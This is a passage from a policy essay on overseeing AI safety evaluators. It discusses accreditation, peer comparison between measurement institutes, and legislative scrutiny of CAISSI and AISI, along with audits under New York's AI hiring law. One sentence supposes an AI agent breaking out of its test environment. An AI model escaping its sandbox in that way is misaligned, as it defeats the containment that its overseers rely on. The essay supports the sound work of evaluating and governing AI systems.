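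ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, bars them from competing with those they accredit, but it lets an organisation linked to the accreditor do so with safeguards such as separate top management and different people making the accreditation decisions. The stricter EU Regulation 765/2008 allows each member state only one national accreditor, which may not sell consultancy, offer any service that testing or certification bodies provide, or hold a financial or managerial interest in such a body. A member state's institute that tested AI models therefore could not also be the national accreditor.

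NIST houses both CAISSI and the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which accredits laboratories in fields from asbestos analysis to computer security. CAISSI has no permanent leader, and the head of NIST is also its acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Separate management might normally make the two programs independent enough, but NVLAP could hardly accredit CAISSI while both answer to the same person. A private evaluator whose results contradicted CAISSI's might also wonder whether NVLAP would treat it fairly.

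NIST already combines several jobs in its programme for encryption products. It writes the security standard and, through NVLAP, accredits private laboratories to test products against it. NIST and a Canadian agency then review the laboratories' reports and issue certificates. Leaving the testing to others offers little protection if the standard itself is wrong. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. NIST withdrew the method only in 2014, after leaked documents raised suspicions that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness. Until then, a laboratory could have tested a product perfectly against the standard and still passed it with the flaw.

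The Microsoft researchers could find the problem because NIST had published the method. EO 14409 instead has security agencies write a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch errors. It proposes that research centres under contract to the Defense Department act as independent assessors, since they have staff with security clearances and do not depend on developers' fees. But they depend on government contracts, so they would find it easier to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA.

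For the UK, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a cleaner division of roles. AISI would help to write requirements for evaluators of AI in critical services such as power and water, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditor, would decide which firms met them. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help British evaluation firms grow and to make its own software, Inspect, the industry's standard tool. An institute with those aims might write requirements that suited Inspect or the firms it favoured. UKAS should therefore be free to accept an evaluator that uses different tools and can show that they work.

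### What ordinary accreditation could check

An accreditor can assess a government laboratory the same way it assesses a private one. ANAB, an outside body, accredits the FBI's forensic laboratory. AISI could ask UKAS to accredit it for a narrow task, such as measuring how often a model succeeds at a defined set of network break-ins. An assessor could check whether AISI had validated the tasks, recorded the exact model version and estimated the uncertainty of its results.

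CAISI would need an accreditor outside NIST. ANAB is one candidate, though it would have to find assessors who understand AI testing and can obtain security clearances. It might borrow them from a foreign institute, if the US government allowed that.

Accreditation could expose poor methods or records, but an assessor would have no mandate to ask why an institute never tested for a particular danger. Accreditation would also do little to protect the institute from its own government. An assessor could report that a minister had altered a result, but if a minister merely preferred that the institute not run a certain test, the records might not show it.

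### How national measurement institutes check one another

National measurement institutes had a similar problem. Other laboratories calibrate their equipment against references that these institutes keep, and no higher laboratory exists to check the institutes themselves. In October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French initials).

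1. Specialists choose a measurement that exercises the main techniques in a field, such as the amount of lead in water. One institute organises a *key comparison*, in which every participant measures the same item or samples from the same batch.
2. Each institute submits its result and its uncertainty before it sees anyone else's. If a result looks odd, the organiser may ask the institute to check its arithmetic but may not reveal whether the result is too high or too low.
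3. The organiser calculates a reference value and publishes how far each named institute was from it.
4. Each institute also lists what it claims it can measure, over what range and how accurately. Experts from other institutes review these claims, using the comparisons as evidence. They also review the institute's quality system, which must meet ISO/IEC 17025 whether or not an accreditor has assessed it.
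5. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes the approved claims and the comparison results in a free database. An institute whose later results contradict a claim has to correct or withdraw it.

Suppose the reference value for lead is 50.0 ± 0.3 micrograms per litre and an institute reports 50.6 ± 0.4. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The institute's result differs from the reference by 0.6 ± 0.5, so it does not support the accuracy the institute claims. If the institute had claimed ± 0.8, the difference would have been 0.6 ± 0.85, which is consistent with zero. An institute can therefore do badly by understating its uncertainty, even if its measurement is close. Safety institutes could benefit from the same check, since their scores in the first joint testing exercise differed by many times their stated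 margins.

Reviewers from other institutes have the same reasons to be lenient as college reviewers do. But the published numbers make it harder to be lenient, because a reviewer cannot easily approve a claim that a public result contradicts.

Safety institutes could copy much of this without publishing secrets.

| Step | What safety institutes could do |
|---|---|
| Measure a common item | Use openly available models and models with planted flaws; use unreleased models only where the developer and governments agree |
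| Submit results before seeing others' | Do this even for secret tests, with a cleared organiser if the numbers are sensitive |
| Calculate a reference value | Do this for narrow tasks with checkable answers; elsewhere, report only how far results differ |
| Review claims of ability | Publish the type of test and its uncertainty; let cleared reviewers examine sensitive methods |
| Publish a database | Name each institute's results on open models; for secret models, publish only the gaps between results |

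If two institutes published only the difference between their scores, a criminal who read that they differed by four percentage points would not learn whether the model succeeded 5 percent of the time or 95. The public would still learn of a gap as large as 40 points. An institute might object that publishing the gap embarrassed it without explaining the cause, but measurement institutes accept the same embarrassment.

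Securing participation may be harder than maintaining secrecy. The White House's request to developers suggests that even close allies may not get the same model at the same time. Institutes could start with open models, which they can test without anyone's permission, but good results would be weaker evidence of skill in evaluating a newer, more capable model.

### Oversight by legislators and auditors

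Legislators can ask questions that an accreditor can't, such as whether ministers have ignored an institute's warnings. On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned AISI, government officials and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of legal powers of access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. According to Wired-Gov, an earlier committee asked the government in 2024 to name any developers that refused access before release.

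Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its findings about models. ABC News reports that CAISSI still was not publishing them in November, and that two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. The White House said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. As some observers argue, being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more money and influence. But the government has already put pressure on colleges through their accreditors, and it could just as easily press its own testers to soften a finding.

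Congress could see that reports had stopped but could not tell whether the unpublished tests were any good. When GAO investigated medical laboratories, it could use proficiency scores and repeat inspections. Auditors would need similar records to judge a safety institute. The UK already lets a small committee of parliamentarians see secret material about its intelligence agencies, and a similar committee could examine AISI's sensitive comparisons.

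| | Laboratory accreditation | Published comparisons | Legislators and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the institute? | An outside accreditor | Other institutes | Elected representatives and public auditors |
| What is it best at finding? | Poor methods, records and safeguards | Results that others cannot reproduce | Political interference, waste and missing reports |
| What might it miss? | A danger outside the accredited scope | An error that all institutes share | A technical mistake |
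| What does it need first? | Assessors who understand AI testing | Institutes willing to publish their differences | Reliable evidence about the tests |

If an institute could do only one of these, published comparisons would be the best place to start, because they check its results directly and give accreditors and auditors evidence to use. But comparisons would not protect it from political pressure, so legislators would still need to require it to publish its findings.

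### Should institutes be the main evaluators?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks at who audits what in nine other regulated fields. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Governments tended to be more involved where possible harm to outsiders was large or uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, since there were fewer audits to do.

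Stein and colleagues recommend that safety institutes test models directly for the most serious dangers, especially when testers need to see a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a developer's management and security, and test models with the same access as ordinary users. Institutes would also help develop standards and review other auditors' work. The institutes would therefore do most of the jobs that laboratory accreditation tries to keep apart.

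The case studies show how governments divide the work, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well each arrangement works. They assume that audits work better when the auditor's strengths suit the risk, which is plausible, but history and politics also shape these systems. For example, the fact that private agencies rated risky securities before the 2008 crisis does not show that they were the right choice.

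Two of the arguments for public testing still look strong. An institute doesn't need a developer's fee to survive, and its staff can see classified information about weapons. But the second argument doesn't apply to all test design. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the work of designing tests for biological risks needs no security clearance. A test can check, for instance, whether a model helps a novice fix a harmless laboratory procedure. They add that outside organisations can experiment more freely and repeat one another's work.

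Events since 2024 have weakened the case for relying mainly on institutes. Stein and colleagues expected public scrutiny to keep public bodies independent, but the public can't scrutinise findings that CAISI doesn't publish. They also estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40, with nothing left for computing. AISI has about eight times that budget, yet it lost access for 17 days. Private evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found faults they would have missed with ordinary access.

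Government institutes could reasonably do the tests that need secret information, leave the rest to private evaluators, and repeat a sample of those evaluators' tests. A separate accreditor would decide what to do about evaluators whose results the institutes could not reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would at least keep those decisions away from CAISI. If an institute and a private evaluator got different results, the accreditor should ask a third team to repeat the test before assuming that the institute was right.

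## Where does the comparison break down, and is accreditation premature?

AI evaluation differs from college review and laboratory testing in ways that change what we can learn from them. The UK government has also concluded that it is too early to rely on accrediting AI evaluators.

### A handful of clients

A college accreditor with hundreds of members can usually expel one without losing much in dues, but only a few developers build the most advanced AI models. The lesson from ACICS and Gujarat about depending on a client's money therefore applies even more strongly to AI.

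Another lesson doesn't carry over because there are so few AI developers. GAO exposed weak oversight by comparing the worst quarter of thousands of colleges with the best quarter, and nobody could do that with five developers. But with so few, a regulator could have inspectors examine every developer each year, which no college accreditor could do with its colleges.

These problems mainly affect evaluators of the most advanced models. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, its term for measuring and reporting whether AI systems deserve trust. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of that market. Still, a firm that checks hiring software or medical chatbots could have hundreds of clients, and the comparison with laboratories fits such a firm much better.

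### Models change faster than reviews

A college may go ten years between full reviews, while a laboratory accreditor must visit at least every two years. If a developer releases a new model every four months, an evaluator could test six of them between visits on the laboratory schedule. The skills the evaluator needs may also change. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that evaluating the most advanced systems takes different skills from evaluating older AI that only makes predictions.

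Accreditation applies to the evaluator, not the model, so a new model doesn't automatically make it obsolete. A laboratory can still measure lead after a town changes its water supply. But a year after an evaluator earns its accreditation by testing chatbots, its clients may want it to test agents.

A precise scope of accreditation goes out of date sooner. The UK government's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) observes that more detailed certificates tend to be valid for less time. If a scope names one set of hacking tasks and one version of the testing software, a buyer knows exactly what the evaluator can do, but the scope may be out of date within months.

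The speed of change is therefore a reason to use proficiency tests, which don't require a visit, rather than copy long review cycles.

### Disasters are too rare to learn from

Suppose each model that a careful evaluator approves has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and each model that a careless one approves has a 3 in 1,000 chance. Each evaluator approves 20 models a year. After five years, the careful evaluator has a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 74 percent chance. A regulator who saw two clean records would have very little idea which evaluator to trust.

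College accreditors get far more feedback than accreditors of AI evaluators would, because every year thousands of former students either repay their loans or default. For catastrophic risks, there is too little feedback to judge evaluators by how their verdicts turned out. Planted flaws and repeated tests therefore matter more, since they can reveal evaluators' mistakes before a disaster happens.

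Lesser incidents can also help. The UK government points to aviation, where people who work on safety share information and experience. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment without doing damage, an accreditor could check whether the model's evaluators had warned of the danger.

Everyday uses of AI don't have this problem. A hiring tool may reject thousands of applicants a year, so an accreditor could compare an evaluator's verdict on the tool with what happened to those applicants.

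### Developers know more than their evaluators

A dean who visits another college to review it knows roughly as much about running a college as her hosts do, but AI evaluators often know less than the people they assess. According to the UK government, outside firms often lack insight into how developers build AI, which may make it harder for them to design tests for new systems. This weakens the case for peer review in AI, because many of the best-informed peers work for developers and have an interest in the result.

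An evaluator normally knows less than the organization it evaluates, and it can often narrow that gap by reading records, as TÜV Rheinland could have done with PIP's invoices. But an AI developer may not know everything its own model can do, so its records may not contain what the evaluator needs to know.

An evaluator therefore needs access to the model as well as the files, which strengthens the case for giving evaluators a legal right of access. Developers worry that such access would expose their secrets. The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let an evaluator test a system while keeping its details confidential.

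### When AI does the evaluating

Evaluators also use AI to grade answers and compile reports. Groves and colleagues describe AI-powered dashboards that collect a company's data and automatically produce a report on its compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. An accreditor who checks the staff's qualifications will learn little about whether such a tool works, so the attention that college and laboratory accreditors give to people is less useful here.

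The laboratory's rules for instruments become more useful. An evaluator can treat its AI grader like a laboratory balance, recording its version and rechecking it against human graders whenever the version changes. This check matters because AI judges often disagreed with people in the third international testing exercise.

AI graders also create a conflict of interest that laboratories don't face. An evaluator might use one developer's model to grade that developer's next model, and the two may have the same blind spots. If most evaluators use the same grader, they will also make the same mistakes. But an accreditor can rerun an automated test cheaply.

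### The case for waiting

None of these differences makes accreditation impossible, but some people think governments should hold off anyway. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An accreditor needs settled methods against which to judge an evaluator.
2. AI evaluation has few settled methods.
3. Accreditation without them would lead buyers to trust poor evaluators, freeze today's weak methods and shut out newcomers who can't afford the process.
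4. Governments should therefore wait.

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying individuals, certifying the methods that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It decided in September 2025 that the market was "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from the last two. Firms offer such varied services that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all, and few relevant standards exist. Certifying methods might also suggest "consensus where it does not exist".

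It cited some evidence for these worries. According to one report, as many as 38 percent of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. In a 2021 survey about a scheme for certifying cybersecurity products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

The government did not reject accreditation altogether. UKAS, the national accreditor, was already piloting accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems. The government thought such certificates might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term, although a well-managed firm can still run a poor test.

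The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, the state's bill to register AI auditors, on similar grounds. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a hearing, reports that the Chamber called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors' quality. The Chamber warned that a register without such standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. The committee advanced the bill 11 to 2.

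The Chamber represents businesses, some of which would rather not be audited, but its argument deserves an answer whatever its motive. The argument applies less to a register than to accreditation, because a register can list evaluators without implying that they are competent.

### What an accreditor can do without settled methods

Accreditation doesn't always need settled methods. A laboratory can win accreditation for a method it developed itself if it shows by experiment that the method works. An evaluator could similarly show that its method finds planted flaws, even if no other evaluator uses it. But this kind of test works only where someone knows the right answer, so accrediting estimates of the chance of a catastrophe would still require settled methods.

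An accreditor can also enforce rules on independence, records and disclosure before anyone agrees on a test. It can check whether an evaluator owns shares in a client, kept the model's raw answers and told readers what the client had withheld. AB 1405 contains such rules. They are worth having, but they catch dishonest evaluators better than unskilled ones.

Narrow, short approvals, such as Singapore's 12-month ones, reduce the risk of locking in weak methods, but they can make it harder for new firms to enter. If each assessment costs $40,000, a firm that needs approval for four kinds of test will pay $160,000 a year under annual renewal, compared with an average of $32,000 a year if approvals last five years. Singapore avoids this problem by charging nothing. An accreditor that needs the income could replace most yearly visits with a remote practical exam.

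### The worry about false assurance

These replies don't fully answer the worry that buyers will trust accredited evaluators too much. Suppose 40 out of 100 evaluators would catch a serious fault in a model, and 60 would miss it. If an accreditor that relies on paperwork approves 90 percent of the good evaluators and 60 percent of the poor ones, it approves 36 of each.

A buyer who picks an accredited firm at random now has a 50 percent chance of getting a good one, a small improvement on 40 percent. But if she thinks the chance is 95 percent and stops checking firms herself, she may be worse off than before. If the accreditor added a practical exam that only 20 percent of the poor firms could pass, it would approve 36 good firms and 12 poor ones, and her chance would rise to 75 percent.

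The danger depends on how far buyers' trust exceeds what the accreditor has checked. A narrow scope helps only if buyers read it, and a hospital manager who sees the word "accredited" may not. An accreditor could require evaluators to print the scope and expiry date beside its logo. It could also publish how often the evaluators it accredits miss planted flaws, so that buyers could judge how much checking they still need to do.

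Waiting to accredit evaluators also risks false assurance. Large companies already choose evaluators by reputation, and the UK government found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It set no test for when the market would be mature enough for accreditation. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, even if no one has accredited the auditors by then.

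### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires audits but sets few requirements for the auditors. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may rely mainly on an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

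The auditor must be independent but doesn't need a licence or accreditation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The rules do require the auditor to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city sets no pass mark.

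In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants in autumn 2023. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city. Most of the employers recruit Cornell University students, so the results may not represent other parts of the job market.

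The figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that published nothing might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the tool didn't influence its decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from evasion. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The results that employers did publish looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market would fall short, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

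Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although nearly all companies on that list use software to handle job applications. The gap is large, though not all such software falls under the law.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could change the results. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced ten of them. The women's ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.74 if all 40 were women and rise to 0.98 if they were all men.

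The prescribed calculation may also not match how employers use a tool. When a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 20 of 1,000 applicants could still exclude a group that does well on this measure.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Combined figures could hide this, because a tool that favours one group for some jobs and another for others may look fair on average. Yet when the law took effect, news coverage said companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", according to Gerchick and colleagues. Opponents of early accreditation fear this kind of false assurance.

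### Who checked the audits?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. Some of these concerned auditors' independence and methods, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a firm that offers AI audits.

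The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer reviews of audits with help from the city's technology office. It declined to create a way to find violations that nobody had complained about. That refusal may matter less in future because, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has gained money, staff and a new research division, and its recent work has targeted algorithmic decisions.

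An accreditor could have prevented some of these failures by turning away auditors with conflicts of interest and questioning reports with large gaps in their data. But it couldn't have made employers admit that the law applied to them or publish bad results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

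New York's experience also gives some support to delaying accreditation. An auditor can follow the formula in the city's rules exactly and still produce a misleading result. An accreditor that checked only whether the formula had been applied correctly would approve that auditor.

### Certifying people instead of firms

The UK government would rather start with individuals. It plans to bring together a group of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills the work requires. The group could later certify or register people, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government's example is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for security specialists.

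This approach faces much the same difficulty as accrediting firms, because the government concedes that nobody is sure which combination of skills the work requires. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or near the field. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but they did not agree on how much of each is needed, how to apply it or who should issue certificates. Many proposed their own organisations as the issuer.

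One interviewee complained that some certificates "just look nice", and another said that many experienced people don't need one. Groves and colleagues warn that if experienced people don't bother to get certified, a certificate could become a sign that its holder is new to the job. They also recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, because someone with a general certificate might approve a financial product without understanding finance. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the problems seem plausible.

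Certifying people has some advantages. A certificate goes with its holder to a new job, so a start-up with two certified testers could show their skill before it could afford accreditation. A professional body could also revoke a dishonest tester's certificate, even if her employer wanted to keep her.

But a tester usually doesn't decide who pays her firm, what the client must hand over or whether the report is published. The two approaches therefore work better together, with practical exams for testers and checks on firms' contracts, independence and records.

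### Liability, insurance and open competition

A government could also let courts punish evaluators whose bad evaluations cause harm. The main advantage is that nobody has to define a good method in advance. But to sue, an injured person must be able to trace the harm to the evaluation. A careless evaluator of advanced models may face no such claim for years, and then face one far larger than it could pay.

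Liability can also discourage disclosure. A New York employer that publishes an impact ratio below 0.8 may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, so some employers may prefer to hide the audit. Legislators could protect employers that publish a bad result and promptly fix the tool, although too much protection would leave rejected applicants without a remedy.

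Insurers normally use past claims to set their prices. They could do this for hiring software, but they have no history of AI catastrophes to work from. To price catastrophe risk, they would have to rely heavily on evaluators' reports, so they would need to know which evaluators to trust.

Open competition might solve this problem if buyers could tell who did good work. New York more or less tried open competition when its law created a market for auditors without an accreditor. But an employer that mainly wants to comply has little reason to pay extra for an auditor who is likely to find more bias.

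Competition has improved safety in other industries. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed cited Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, gave up its patent rights and ran crash tests to show that the belt worked. Other carmakers adopted it, and governments later made seat belts compulsory. But Groves and colleagues also recall that Volkswagen advertised low diesel emissions while its software made engines look cleaner during official tests. Car buyers could not have discovered this themselves, and it came to light only when American regulators investigated.
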